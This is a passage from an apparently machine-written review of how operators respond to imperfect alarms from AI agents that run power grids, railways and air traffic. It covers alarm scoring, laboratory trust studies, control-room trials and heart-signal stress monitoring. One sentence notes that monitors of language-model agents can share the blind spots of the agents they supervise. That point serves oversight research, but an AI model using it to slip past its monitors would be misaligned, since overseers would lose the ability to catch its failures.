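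The calculation assumes that the recorded and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so a new case could just as well have been one of the recorded ones. A new power station, a rebuilt substation or a retrained agent can break this assumption. If new kinds of failure receive lower scores, a threshold designed to miss 10% of failures might miss 30% of the new ones. The calculation would not reveal the higher miss rate.

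*Trustworthiness Layer for Foundation Models in Power Systems* (2026) examines this problem for the related task of predicting which line losses would endanger a grid. It applies conformal prediction to a graph neural network trained on the loss of one or two elements, then tests the network on up to five simultaneous losses. Such tests matter because operators most need warnings in unusual situations, where recorded cases are least likely to be a good guide.

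One remedy is to collect new failures and recalculate the threshold. A simulator can produce 99 failures quickly if someone has updated it to match the grid. On a real grid where the controller needed an operator's help once a month, collecting that many would take more than eight years.

### Applying a predictor to another agent

A predictor learns the weaknesses of the agents in its training data. The same overload may lead to a blackout under one agent and a quick recovery under another. The groups of failures show that weaknesses differ a great deal between the do-nothing agent and the two that switch substations. Agent identity was also the 17th most useful variable for LightGBM.

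Lehna and colleagues trained and tested their models on the same three agents, so their 87% doesn't show how well a model would predict the failures of a fourth. Someone could start to test this with their published data by training a model on two of the agents and testing it on the third. Even a good result would be limited evidence, because the topology agent is an extension of the Senior agent and therefore similar to it.

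The problem also arises each time a designer improves an agent. The new version may no longer fail in the ways the predictor has learned, and as failures become rarer, each new one takes more simulated weeks to collect. Designers could instead train a monitor only on successful runs and have it flag anything unfamiliar, but it would miss familiar situations that the agent cannot handle.

A separate predictor may also share the agent's blind spots. Rabanser and colleagues warn that monitors for language-model agents can inherit the limitations of the agents they supervise, and call for designs in which the two fail independently. A grid agent and its predictor usually learn from the same simulator, so an event missing from the simulator will be new to both.

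No operator took part in these recorded runs, so the predictor's accuracy does not depend on how people respond to its warnings. A false-alarm rate of 6% might lead one operator to check every warning and another to ignore them all.

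## Laboratory experiments on how people respond to imperfect warnings

A simulation can show that a warning came in time and named the right line, but not whether an operator would have acted on it. Psychologists study that question in the laboratory, usually by giving people two jobs at once. A participant might use a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge for faults. An automated aid sounds a warning when it detects a fault. The researchers decide how often the aid misses a fault or gives a false alarm, so they can measure how each kind of error affects behaviour.

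### Compliance and reliance

In papers from 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on a warning system. Compliance means acting when the system gives a warning, and reliance means doing other work when it gives none. For example, a grid operator complies by checking a region as soon as an alarm goes off there, and relies on the agent by spending a quiet hour planning maintenance, confident that it would send an alert if there were a problem.

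On this account, false alarms should reduce compliance because they make a warning less informative, while misses should reduce reliance because they make the absence of a warning less informative.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested 32 students on a joystick task while they also watched a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for faults. Each of the 80 scored trials lasted 30 seconds, and half contained a fault. One group had no warning aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid caught every fault but gave 32 false alarms, while a fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 faults. Both imperfect aids were therefore right in 60% of trials, and the participants knew which kind of error to expect.

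| | No aid | Perfect aid | False alarms only | Misses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Joystick error** (lower is better) | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |
| **Sensitivity to faults** (higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| **Response time, all faults** | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| **Response time after a true warning** | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Sensitivity measures how well people tell faults from safe readings, and a score of zero means they are guessing. Dixon and colleagues print the first two joystick figures the other way round, but this must be a mistake because they describe the perfect aid as the better condition.

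People who used the aid that gave false alarms but never missed a fault did worse at both tasks than people who had no aid. The 2021 alarm score has no penalty for false alarms, so a similar agent could do very well on it if its attention budget lasted.

### Evidence against a clean separation

As predicted, misses made people worse at the joystick task, presumably because they looked at the gauge more often, but people still responded to warnings as fast as those with the perfect aid.

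False alarms harmed performance more than predicted. They made responses to true warnings about four times slower and made people worse at the joystick task while the aid was silent, even though it never stayed silent when a warning was needed. The test statistics imply differences of about 1.8 and 1.9 standard deviations from the group with the perfect aid. These effects are very large, but the estimates are rough because each group had only eight people.

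Part of the effect on reliance may come from the experiment's design. The false-alarm aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the trial started. Participants who glanced at the gauge early may have been preparing for an almost certain warning. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but noted that participants' decisions were slower, whereas preparation should have made them faster.

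*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) had already reported eye-tracking evidence consistent with this. Frequent false alarms drew people's gaze towards the gauges and away from their other tasks.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested aids that gave false alarms and also missed targets. Sixty students looked at blurred digits for two seconds and decided whether a 3 was among them. Before they looked, the aid showed a red cue if it had found a 3 and a green cue if it had not. Green cues were right 90% of the time in both of the groups compared. Students relied on them in the group where 95% of red cues were right but showed no reliance on them in the group where only 75% were, a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations. Making the green cues more accurate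 had no significant effect on compliance with the red ones.

Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so that any sign of unreliability makes them stop relying on the absence of a warning. The common explanation that people notice false alarms more easily than misses doesn't fit this experiment well, because every trial had a visible cue and ended with feedback.

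Other experiments disagree about whether false alarms or misses are worse. Schuler (2024), in the dissertation *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which compliance fell by about 25% when the share of true warnings dropped from 90% to 70%. Reliance fell by the same amount when the share of correct silences dropped only from 98% to 93%. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots did better with an aid that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that made equal numbers of each. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) also compares the two errors, using a simulated drone that has to avoid collisions.

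Compliance and reliance are therefore worth measuring separately, but false alarms can damage both. There is no general weighting of false alarms against misses that a competition could adopt, because the right weighting depends on the task and on how easily people can check a warning.

### Calibrated trust and checking

Lee and See describe calibrated trust as trust that matches what the automation can do. Someone with calibrated trust may still follow an aid more often than it is right. Suppose that 70% of an aid's warnings are true and nobody can check them. Someone who follows every warning will be right 70% of the time, while someone who follows 70% of them at random will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). People often use something like the second strategy, which psychologists call probability matching.

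Schuler combined the results of 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once. For every 10-percentage-point rise in the share of warnings that were true, the share people followed without checking rose by about 7 points. For every 10-point rise in the share of silences that were correct, the share people relied on rose by about 9 points. People checked less as the aid improved. They switched from mostly checking to mostly following when around 70% of warnings or 60% of silences were correct, but the data on checking came from only three articles for warnings and two for silences.

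People ignore fewer warnings when they can check whether the warnings are true. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues in a simulated chemical plant, where between 10% and 90% of the warnings were true. When participants could not check, many ignored nearly all warnings from the less accurate aids. They ignored far fewer when they could check, even if checking took more effort, but began ignoring warnings again when the researchers made their other task harder.

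Schuler also sets out a formula, which he credits to Yang, for when checking is worthwhile. Let P be the share of warnings that are true and c the cost of a check. M is the difference in value between acting on a real failure and missing it, and F is the difference between leaving a safe system alone and acting on a false alarm. If a check always reveals the truth, the person should

- ignore the warning if P is below c/M;
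- check it if P is between c/M and 1 − c/F;
- act at once if P is above 1 − c/F.

This assumes that checking is cheap enough for the middle range to exist.

Roughly one in 17 of the alarms from the 2021 L2RPN winner was a valid warning of a blackout. By this formula, an operator who has time should still check them all if catching a blackout is worth more than 17 checks, which it almost certainly is. But an alarm that names one of three regions leaves about a dozen substations to examine. A more precise alarm would reduce the work of each check, a benefit that the competition's bonus for the right region does not measure. The experiments suggest that busy people would start ignoring these alarms well before the formula would justify doing so.

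### How reliable an aid must be

The most widely cited threshold for an imperfect aid to help rather than hurt is 70% reliability. Wickens and Dixon derived it in 2007 from 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored each comparison as positive if the aid significantly helped, negative if it significantly hurt, and zero otherwise. They fitted a straight line to the scores against the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero where the aid was right 70% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

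Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They replaced the coarse scores with effect sizes, the difference between the two conditions divided by the spread of the results. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they obtained

effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

which is zero at 65%. But the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, and reliability explained only 24% of the variation.

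Rein and colleagues also found that the aid made performance worse in only two of the 12 studies. The same research group ran both studies, using similar tasks, and no crossing point could be calculated without them. Xu, Ma and colleagues put the threshold at about 55% for a vehicle-recognition task in *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks*. The 70% figure is therefore a rough summary of particular experiments, and designers should not treat it as a standard.

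The figure is even harder to apply to rare failures, because reliability here means the share of all cases, including those with no alarm, in which the aid is right. The cargo scanner in Cazares's example is right about 95% of the time, yet only 15% of its alarms are true. If it were switched off, its silence would be correct for 99% of items. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with a program that predicts when aircraft will come too close together. It passed the 65% threshold when they counted every correct silence and failed when they counted none.

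Rein and colleagues found no reliable link between the share of an aid's warnings that were true and how much the aid helped. In one visual search experiment, only 23% of the warnings were true, yet the aid improved performance by one to two standard deviations. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, 56% of the false-alarm aid's warnings were true, yet it seriously harmed performance. The number of tasks may explain some of the difference, because participants in the visual search experiment had only one, while those in Dixon and colleagues' experiment had a second, as grid operators usually will.

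Professional experience may also matter. Rein and colleagues included an experiment with certified air traffic controllers. An aid whose only errors were false alarms gave them a moderate benefit (0.49 standard deviations) at 75% reliability, while an aid whose only errors were misses gave almost no benefit (0.07) at 67% reliability.

Designers cannot expect people to stop using an aid once it becomes harmful. Wickens and Colcombe note that people may keep depending on an unreliable aid when they would do better to ignore it.

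### Measuring trust, attention and workload

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it by asking people. In a widely used questionnaire published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, people rate 12 statements about a system on a seven-point scale. Researchers often give such questionnaires at the end of a session, which doesn't show how trust changed during the session. Schuler instead had 125 students move a slider after every trial to show how much they trusted the aid.

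Researchers also record people's behaviour, including how often they follow a warning, how quickly they respond and how often they check it. These records directly show how much people depend on the aid, but not why. Someone may follow a warning because they trust the aid or because they have no time to check.

How much people say they trust an aid often does not match how much they depend on it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. A person who reports more trust than a colleague will not necessarily depend on the aid more. A grid company could therefore survey its operators about their trust in an agent and still not know which of them would act on its alarms.

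Eye trackers measure attention more directly, by recording where people look and for how long. People who trust a machine should in principle need to watch it less, and *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* starts from earlier observations that suggested this negative link between trust and attention. But gaze can be ambiguous, since a long look at a display may mean concentration, interest or confusion.

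For workload, the usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, which covers mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what will probably happen next. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) estimates it from people's own ratings, and its standard score is

understanding − (demand − supply)

where demand is how much attention the situation requires and supply is how much the person has available. People can rate their own awareness highly without knowing what they have missed, so other methods ask them questions about the situation while they work.

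### A simulated control room with AI support

Most of these experiments use abstract tasks. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, came closer to a real control room by having 47 students run a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde. Each student faced three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes:

1. The automatic pressure control in a methanol tank failed, so the student had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand.
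2. The main nitrogen supply failed. The student had to switch to a backup that started slowly, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime.
3. A temperature control failed and the obvious remedy did not work. While a field operator dealt with the fault, the student had to keep the reactor from overheating as further alarms came in.

Both groups could read procedures on screen. One group also had an AI panel that predicted the cause of a problem before the alarm and recommended what to do. A model built from expert knowledge identified the fault and the relevant procedure, and a reinforcement-learning agent calculated the exact control setting. The panel blinked whenever its advice changed.

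The group with AI support reacted and recovered faster, had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload, but the two groups were about equally successful at recovering the plant. Students most needed help when several alarms came together, but Abbas and colleagues observed that those with the AI then found it difficult to recover the plant and follow the advice precisely.

The effect on situation awareness is unclear. The results section reports lower awareness with the AI, while the abstract and conclusion report higher awareness. The study's SART calculation may partly explain the discrepancy. Its printed formula is demand minus supply, without the separate term for understanding, so a lower score is good because the task demanded less attention relative to what people had available. But scores on a second awareness measure were also lower, and the study treats low scores on that measure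 as bad.

The paper also contradicts itself on overall performance, which is better without the AI in the results section but better with it in the discussion. Its group sizes of 23 and 25 add up to 48 instead of 47, and it compares averages without significance tests. The shorter response times are plausible, but the study is weak evidence that AI support improves an operator's understanding.

The physiological measurements are also hard to interpret. The AI group had higher skin conductance, which usually indicates arousal, but also a lower pulse, which usually indicates calm. People who regarded the AI as extra work tended to react faster and have fewer alarms.

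#### Predicting the operator's failure

Abbas and colleagues also trained a hidden Markov model to predict when the student would fail. This type of model assumes that a system moves between states that nobody can observe directly. It learns how likely each state is to follow another and what data each tends to produce, then infers the most probable state from new data. The data were plant readings, alarms and the student's actions, such as opening a procedure or switching a control to manual. One of the three hidden states corresponded to failing the task.

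In the third scenario, the model identified failures with 95.8% accuracy. Abbas and colleagues write that it could do so "well in advance", but they don't give a lead time or a false-alarm rate, or describe any test on new participants. If the accuracy was calculated per participant, it would mean 46 correct predictions out of 48, so a couple of cases could change it noticeably.

The idea is still useful for grid agents. The L2RPN budget judges an operator's attention only from past alarms. A control room could also use signs of how the operator is coping, and have the agent call for help earlier when the operator is struggling. That would require a model tested on people who were not in its training data.

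### Stating how uncertain a warning is

An agent could give the operator a probability, such as a 30% chance of a blackout within the hour, instead of an on-off warning. The operator could then deal with the most serious warning first, but experiments show smaller benefits than one might expect.

In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an automated aid gave people a judgement and an estimate of its certainty on every trial. The aid was fairly accurate, but people combined its advice with their own judgement poorly. They performed close to the level of the least efficient strategy the researchers modelled, and much worse than pairs of people working together.

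Schuler describes a 1988 experiment by Sorkin and colleagues in which warnings with four levels of likelihood worked better than on-off warnings only when the participants' other task was hard. This is encouraging for busy control rooms, but only six students took part. In another experiment Schuler describes, participants relied on an aid more appropriately when they knew what share of its warnings were true. In a third, telling participants the aid's hit rate and the share of safe cases in which it stayed silent brought no improvement. Schuler's own participants adjusted their behaviour slightly faster when they had information about how likely the aid was to be right.

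The wording of statistics can strongly affect how well people interpret them. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 physicians the figures they needed to work out how likely a patient with a positive test was to have a disease. The physicians got 10% of the answers right when the figures were probabilities and 46% when they were counts of patients. For a grid operator, "2 of the last 30 alarms like this came before a blackout" may therefore be more useful than a hit rate and a false-alarm rate.

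### Testing the competitions' assumptions

These experiments can show whether the effects L2RPN assumes in people run in the right direction, but they cannot determine what numerical values it should use. Most participants were students with about an hour of practice and little at stake. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment a fault occurred about once a minute, while L2RPN's 2021 winner lost the grid about once every 16 simulated days. Participants also saw on screen after each trial whether they had been right. Real operators rarely get such feedback and may never learn whether a warning they acted on was true, so they would probably take much longer to judge an agent accurately.

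#### Every alarm costs the same

In the experiments, false alarms slowed people's responses to later warnings and drew their attention to the gauge even when the aid was silent. These findings contradict the attention budget's rule of deducting the same amount for true and false alarms. How much attention an alarm takes also depends on how hard it is to check and on what else the person is doing. The organisers can tell from the simulator which alarms came before a blackout, so they could easily deduct more for the false ones. They would still need data from real operators to decide how much more.

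#### Attention recovers at a steady rate

None of these experiments lasted long enough to test the budget's 16-hour recovery from an alarm, but there are two reasons to doubt that attention returns at a steady rate.

Schuler describes a simulation by Hutchinson and colleagues in which people classified underwater vessels with an aid whose reliability changed. Their use of it rose slowly when it became more reliable and fell by a larger amount when it became less reliable. Trust seems to depend on the evidence people receive, and on a quiet day an operator gets little new evidence about an agent whose last three alarms were false.

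The second concerns vigilance, which, as Bainbridge noted, fades when very little happens. After a quiet day, an operator may well be less tired of alarms but may also be watching the grid less closely. The budget represents only the reduction in alarm fatigue.

#### An unwarned failure causes a large loss of trust

Gérard and Manzey found that a small increase in misses led to a large drop in reliance, which supports Marot and colleagues' view that an unwarned failure badly damages trust. Dixon and colleagues' participants also became very watchful, wrongly accepting the aid's silence only 5% of the time when it missed a fault.

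But misses did not make people less willing to act on a warning in either Dixon and colleagues' experiment or Wiczorek and colleagues'. After a blackout that came without warning, an operator would probably watch the grid more closely and still respond quickly to the next alarm. A simulation with a single trust value that drops after the blackout would wrongly predict that the operator would also take the next alarm less seriously. The simulation would need at least two values, one for compliance and one for reliance, and false alarms would have to be able to lower both.

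## Trials with professional operators in power, rail and air traffic

Professional operators know their network, have trained for emergencies and are accountable for the result, so they may treat a warning quite differently than students in a laboratory would. Operators are also few and busy, so trials with them tend to be small. The fullest published trial of an AI tool in a grid control room examined whether operators could use and accept its advice, but not how they responded to its warnings.

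### GridOptions at TenneT

TenneT runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. Its control room uses GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision-support tools that a grid company has deployed. GridOptions looks up to 24 hours ahead for congestion, which occurs when power flows would overload parts of the grid, and searches for switching actions that would prevent it.

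The search produces several strategies that differ in how well they protect the grid and how complicated they are to carry out. According to the conference paper *GridOptions Tool*, these strategies were significantly better than both taking no switching action and the strategies that operators already knew. The operator compares the options, chooses one and gives the switching instructions by telephone.

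*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) explains why a tool should give operators evidence for and against several options. An operator who receives a single recommendation can only accept or reject it. Comparing options lets operators apply their own expertise, which should make them less likely to rely on the tool too much or too little.

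GridOptions never controls the grid, so it does not hand back control or warn of its own failures. A trial of the tool can show how operators work with AI advice, but it cannot directly test the kind of warning that L2RPN scores.

#### How the researchers tested it

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, studied all eight senior operators who used GridOptions. Each had a separate session in the control room, filled in a questionnaire about trust and acceptance, and worked through 11 small tasks. The researchers recorded whether the operator completed each task alone, completed it with help or failed.

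Three of the eight then did a second session. The researchers recorded them carrying out a few broader tasks in their own way, and afterwards the three rated their workload and the tool's usability. One of them had done less well in the first session. The researchers chose the other two because they had done very well in it, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the ratings.

| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
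|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |
| Match with the expected way of working | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between operators | 99.3 | 3 |

No operator failed a task. Four needed no help, two asked only about the drawings that show the exact switching actions, and two asked for help more often. In the usability ratings, the three operators scored the tool's integration lowest, at 3 or 4 on a five-point scale.

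The trust score is harder to interpret. The questionnaire covered familiarity with AI tools, general confidence in them and willingness to use them daily. The operators had little experience with AI, were neutral about relying on it and disagreed about how much transparency they needed, but were positive about its potential to support their work. The score of 69 combines all these attitudes and doesn't show whether the operators' trust was calibrated to the quality of the advice.

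#### Recording what operators do

The last two measures in the table are new, and researchers could adapt them to test warnings. Viebahn and colleagues listed the 20 steps they expected an operator to take, such as finding the congested hours, opening the detailed table and comparing strategies. When they checked the recordings against this list, the only difference was that operators sometimes skipped the last two steps (opening a substation drawing and looking up the switching actions) because they already knew the actions.

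In a trial of alarms, the same method could show whether an operator looked at the right region, confirmed the problem and considered more than one remedy before acting. This would give more direct evidence of reliance than a questionnaire. But a higher consistency score would not always be better, because the score would fall when an operator spots an error in the AI's advice and departs from the usual steps, or when an experienced operator skips a step that has become unnecessary.

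#### What the scores leave open

The trial's most important gap is that the AI never gave poor advice during the sessions, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge. An operator who checked every strategy and one who accepted the first on the list could both have done well, so the trial cannot show whether offering several options prevents over-reliance.

Viebahn and colleagues also point out that a high workload or a more stressful situation might have produced different results. There is reason to expect this, since participants in the laboratory experiments ignored more warnings when their other task became harder. A workload score of zero is also a poor baseline for comparing future tools, because none can score lower.

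The operators' task performance may have varied more than reported. Viebahn and colleagues give a standard deviation of 6.1, but four operators completed everything without help, which should give them 100 each. With four scores of 100 and an average of 90, the standard deviation must be at least 10.

The eight operators were all of TenneT's users at the time, but they are a small sample of the people who might use such a tool elsewhere. If 30% of operators at other companies would fail at least one of the tasks, there would still be about a 6% chance that all eight operators in a group would complete every task.

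### How much time operators need

L2RPN's 2021 alarm score has a single ideal lead time of 35 minutes. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) provides evidence that operators' needs vary more than this. In two sessions in TenneT's control room, senior and regional operators explained their reasoning aloud. Their decisions depended strongly on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was. As an event approaches, the forecast improves but operators have less time to act on it.

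| | Day ahead | During the day | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast uncertainty** | High | Medium | Low |
| **Goal** | Explore plans for different forecasts | Prepare a series of plans | Choose one plan quickly |
| **Operator's part** | Identify patterns of congestion | Set priorities and evaluate plans | Set limits on the search and carry out the plan |

Koster and colleagues used these sessions to design a way for an operator and an AI to work together in each period. In the real-time design, the AI notifies the operator when a piece of equipment fails, and the operator first checks the existing plans for that failure. The operator then has the AI search for a remedy that would also let the grid survive a second failure. To get an answer quickly, the operator limits the search to one region and to less than five minutes.

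The five minutes cover only the computer's search, so they do not contradict the 35 minutes that L2RPN allows for a person to study the situation. But the design suggests that the lead time an operator needs depends on preparation. An operator may manage with ten minutes' warning if there is already a plan for the loss of that particular line, but may need more than 35 without one. A fairer score could set a different ideal lead time for each case.

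This also strengthens the case for the 2023 alerts. If the operator receives an alert hours before a line is lost and uses the time to prepare a plan, a much later warning of the failure itself may be enough. However, the 2023 rule gives a last-minute alert as much credit as an early one.

For planning during the day, Koster and colleagues propose that the AI keep testing the operator's chosen plan against new forecasts and alert the operator when the plan's limits are exceeded. The operator would know what the alert meant and could prepare for it. In L2RPN, by contrast, the designers decide when an agent should warn, and the operator may not know what triggered the alarm. Koster and colleagues' proposals are designs for future software, and GridOptions still offers only one-way assistance.

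### A common protocol for power, rail and air traffic

The European project AI4REALNET, which also produced the AINETUS failure predictor, has drawn up a protocol for testing AI on all three kinds of network. The protocol includes 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. The tests run in the simulators Grid2Op for power, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic.

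The indicators cover technical performance and the operator's experience. To test technical performance, the researchers use separate programs to imitate failures and cyberattacks, then measure how well the AI recovers. Two agents with the same survival rate might recover differently. Both might keep the grid running after an attack, but one might restore a safe margin within ten minutes while the other leaves the grid close to its limits for hours. An operator would have more reason to watch the second agent.

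The human side of the protocol covers workload, trust and user experience. Participants work with InteractiveAI, a control-room display that, according to Bessa, combines a live view of the network, a history of events, risk notifications and AI suggestions. Researchers could test warnings by sending operators a known mix of true and false notifications and recording the response to each.

The project considers three arrangements: full human control, humans and AI learning from each other, and full AI control. The same indicator can mean different things in each. For example, a low workload may show that the AI is helping when the human has full control, but under full AI control it may only show that the operator has nothing to do. Bainbridge expected operators' attention and skills to fade in that situation.

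AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* plans two validation campaigns and sets out what the project intends to measure. In May 2026, CORDIS's list of public deliverables included the protocol but no report of results from either campaign.

#### What can carry over between networks

Leyli-abadi and colleagues compared decisions in power, rail and air traffic and found that the criteria for judging them were similar. Trust in the AI and the relevance of its help matter in all three. Rail and air traffic matched most closely, while the consequences of decisions were mostly specific to each field.

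A questionnaire about trust could therefore work in all three fields with small changes, but a warning score would need more adaptation because the failures differ. A grid agent fails when customers lose power. A railway agent might fail by leaving trains blocking each other's way, and an air traffic agent by letting two aircraft come too close. The time available to act also differs. A railway can often stop its trains while a dispatcher studies the problem, but aircraft have to keep flying and the power flows on a grid cannot pause. A missed warning on a railway may therefore mainly cause delays, which would justify a different balance between missed warnings and false alarms.

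Railway dispatchers already have some automated support. The Swiss Federal Railways' Rail Control System monitors traffic in real time and suggests alternative routes, and the German railway has an automatic dispatching assistant. As with GridOptions, tests of these tools should include bad suggestions, because a dispatcher who has accepted dozens of good routes may not look closely at the next one.

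### Attention in air traffic control

According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, the main constraint on how much traffic an airspace can handle is the ability of air traffic controllers to monitor it. Planners balance the expected workload up to seven days ahead by adjusting the flow of flights and assigning controllers.

This is a broader idea of attention than L2RPN's, which counts only alarms. A controller handling 15 aircraft has less attention to spare than one handling five, even if neither has had an alarm. A grid score could account for this by deducting more of the attention budget for each alarm when the operator is busy with maintenance or telephone calls. The organisers would have to add those tasks to the simulation, since the L2RPN operator has no other work.

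The European research programme SESAR has also examined whether a system can direct a controller's attention, a concept called attention guidance. The British air traffic company NATS completed a human performance assessment of the concept in November 2022 (SESAR Joint Undertaking, 2023). After an alarm arrives, the operator still has to find the right part of the screen, a problem that guidance addresses but an attention budget does not. The two best L2RPN agents of 2021 could have made this search harder, because almost none of their valid alarms earned full credit for naming the right region.

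#### Fast simulation and slow people

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulator for training and testing AI controllers. The simulator includes a carefully chosen set of scenarios, certified by the regulator, for studying an agent's strengths and weaknesses. It also measures performance automatically and has an interface for people to take part.

The simulator runs a single sector of airspace at about 50 times real speed, so an AI agent can complete an eight-hour shift in just under ten minutes. A human controller needs the full eight hours, so researchers can test an agent on thousands of shifts but observe people on only a few.

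Trials are also harder to run because failures are rare. The winning agent in the 2021 Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competition failed to keep the grid running about once every 16 simulated days. At that rate, an operator would have to supervise it continuously for nearly 11 months to encounter 20 failures. Researchers therefore have to make failures more frequent in trials, but operators who expect one in every session will probably watch more closely than they would at work. Researchers could partly solve this by adding a few unannounced agent failures to operators' existing simulator training and combining the results from many operators.

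#### Predicting a controller's workload

Cañas, López de Frutos and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Predictive Model of Air Traffic Controller's Mental States*, take a more detailed approach than a fixed budget. Their model is part of CODA, a SESAR project on digital assistants that adapt to the controller. The system works in four stages:

1. It assesses the controller's current state, including workload and stress.
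2. It uses traffic data to predict the tasks that the controller will soon have to perform.
3. It estimates how the complexity of these tasks, the time spent on them and any sources of stress will affect the controller.
4. It adjusts the help it provides, for example by activating a digital assistant.

The model distinguishes the mental resources a task demands, the resources a person has available, and effort, which is the part of those available resources the person applies. In these terms, the L2RPN budget roughly estimates available resources. It assigns a fixed demand to every alarm and does not measure effort.

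Predicting workload could also improve the timing of warnings. If a controller will be busy in 20 minutes, an assistant could report a minor problem now instead of waiting until it becomes urgent.

To set the model's parameters, Cañas and colleagues ran simulations in which they varied the traffic and recorded expert controllers' verbal and physiological responses. They report that the results partly validate the initial parameters and that the formulas for workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance need refining. The project is at an early stage, technology readiness level 2 out of 9. The model is a promising way to represent attention, but a grid company could not yet use it to decide when an agent should stay silent.

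### Measuring the operator's state directly

Another alternative to a modelled budget is to infer the operator's state from the body. AI4REALNET has developed a module that estimates stress and cognitive performance from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The developers intend these estimates to help determine how much autonomy the AI should have, without questioning the operator. They believe that adapting the system in this way could increase trust and acceptance.

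The module trains a separate model for each person. AI4REALNET's *Human Assessment Module* describes the training session:

1. The person sits quietly for ten minutes.
2. The person takes a reaction test, identifying either a large letter or the small letters that form it.
3. The person speaks in public and does mental arithmetic in front of a panel, a standard way to cause stress.
4. The person repeats the reaction test.

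The model learns to connect features of the heart signal, such as the time between beats and how much it varies, with the person's test results and reported stress. In live use, it receives only the heart data and updates its estimates every 60 seconds.

A measurement of this kind has the advantage over the L2RPN budget that it can differ between people and can change for reasons unrelated to alarms, such as a difficult phone call or a poor night's sleep. It is less certain whether the measurement captures the right thing.

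#### Reaction speed and good judgement

The module defines cognitive performance as

accuracy / (average reaction time × standard deviation of reaction times)

A person who gets 90% of the answers right, taking 0.5 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, scores 90 / (0.5 × 0.1) = 1,800. If the person slows down to 0.6 seconds, with the same standard deviation, and gets 99% right, the score falls to 1,650, even though the person makes only a tenth as many mistakes.

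That may be reasonable for a test of quick reactions, but an operator who has half an hour to prevent a blackout needs to understand the grid and compare remedies. Slowing down to avoid a mistake would often be right, so the score could fall when the operator is being suitably careful.

The second reaction test always follows the stressful task, so a change in performance could result from the task, from practice or from the test coming later in the training session. Operators also talk on the telephone for much of their work, and speaking affects breathing and therefore the heartbeat, so a model could partly learn to recognise talking instead of stress.

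#### How accurate such measurements are

The module's documentation gives no accuracy figures, but results from a different system give a rough idea of what is possible. *Synheart Capacity* (2026) combines heart data with electrical measurements of the skin, both from wearable sensors. Its model had a balanced accuracy of 70.0% for stress and 72.2% for effort when tested on people whose data was not used to train it. AI4REALNET's personal models might do better because they learn from the individual operator.

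A system with 70% accuracy would make many mistakes over a shift. Suppose it checks an operator once a minute for eight hours, the operator is overloaded 10% of the time, and the system is right 70% of the time in both states. It would detect overload in about 34 of the 48 overloaded minutes, but would also report overload in about 130 of the other 432, so only about one report in five would be correct. The cargo scanner had the same problem, but here the false alarms are about the operator.

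Averaging over several minutes would remove some of these errors, but it would delay the response and would not help if the system consistently misread a particular person. For now, such a measurement seems better suited to small adjustments, such as delaying a routine message, than to deciding whether to warn an operator of a blackout.

#### Which way should the system adapt?

Even a perfect measurement of operator stress would leave a hard decision about how the agent should respond. It could take over more of the work or call a colleague to help. Taking over may be sensible during a busy but ordinary hour. But a rule that gives the agent more autonomy whenever stress rises could be dangerous in an emergency, because the events that put an operator under stress, such as the loss of several lines, are also the ones the agent is most likely to mishandle.

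The system should therefore combine estimates of the operator's state and the agent's chance of failure. If the operator is overloaded and the agent is unlikely to fail, the agent can take on more work. If the agent is likely to fail too, the system should warn a second person. AI4REALNET is developing both a failure predictor and the heart-signal module, so it has the components to test this rule.

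#### Privacy

INESC TEC (2026), the Portuguese research institute that leads AI4REALNET, presented the module in April 2026 at a workshop with psychologists from the Technical University of Dresden and the German railway company Deutsche Bahn. Participants discussed how hard it is to define and measure stress, which people experience differently. They also raised concerns about privacy, surveillance and the misuse of performance data.

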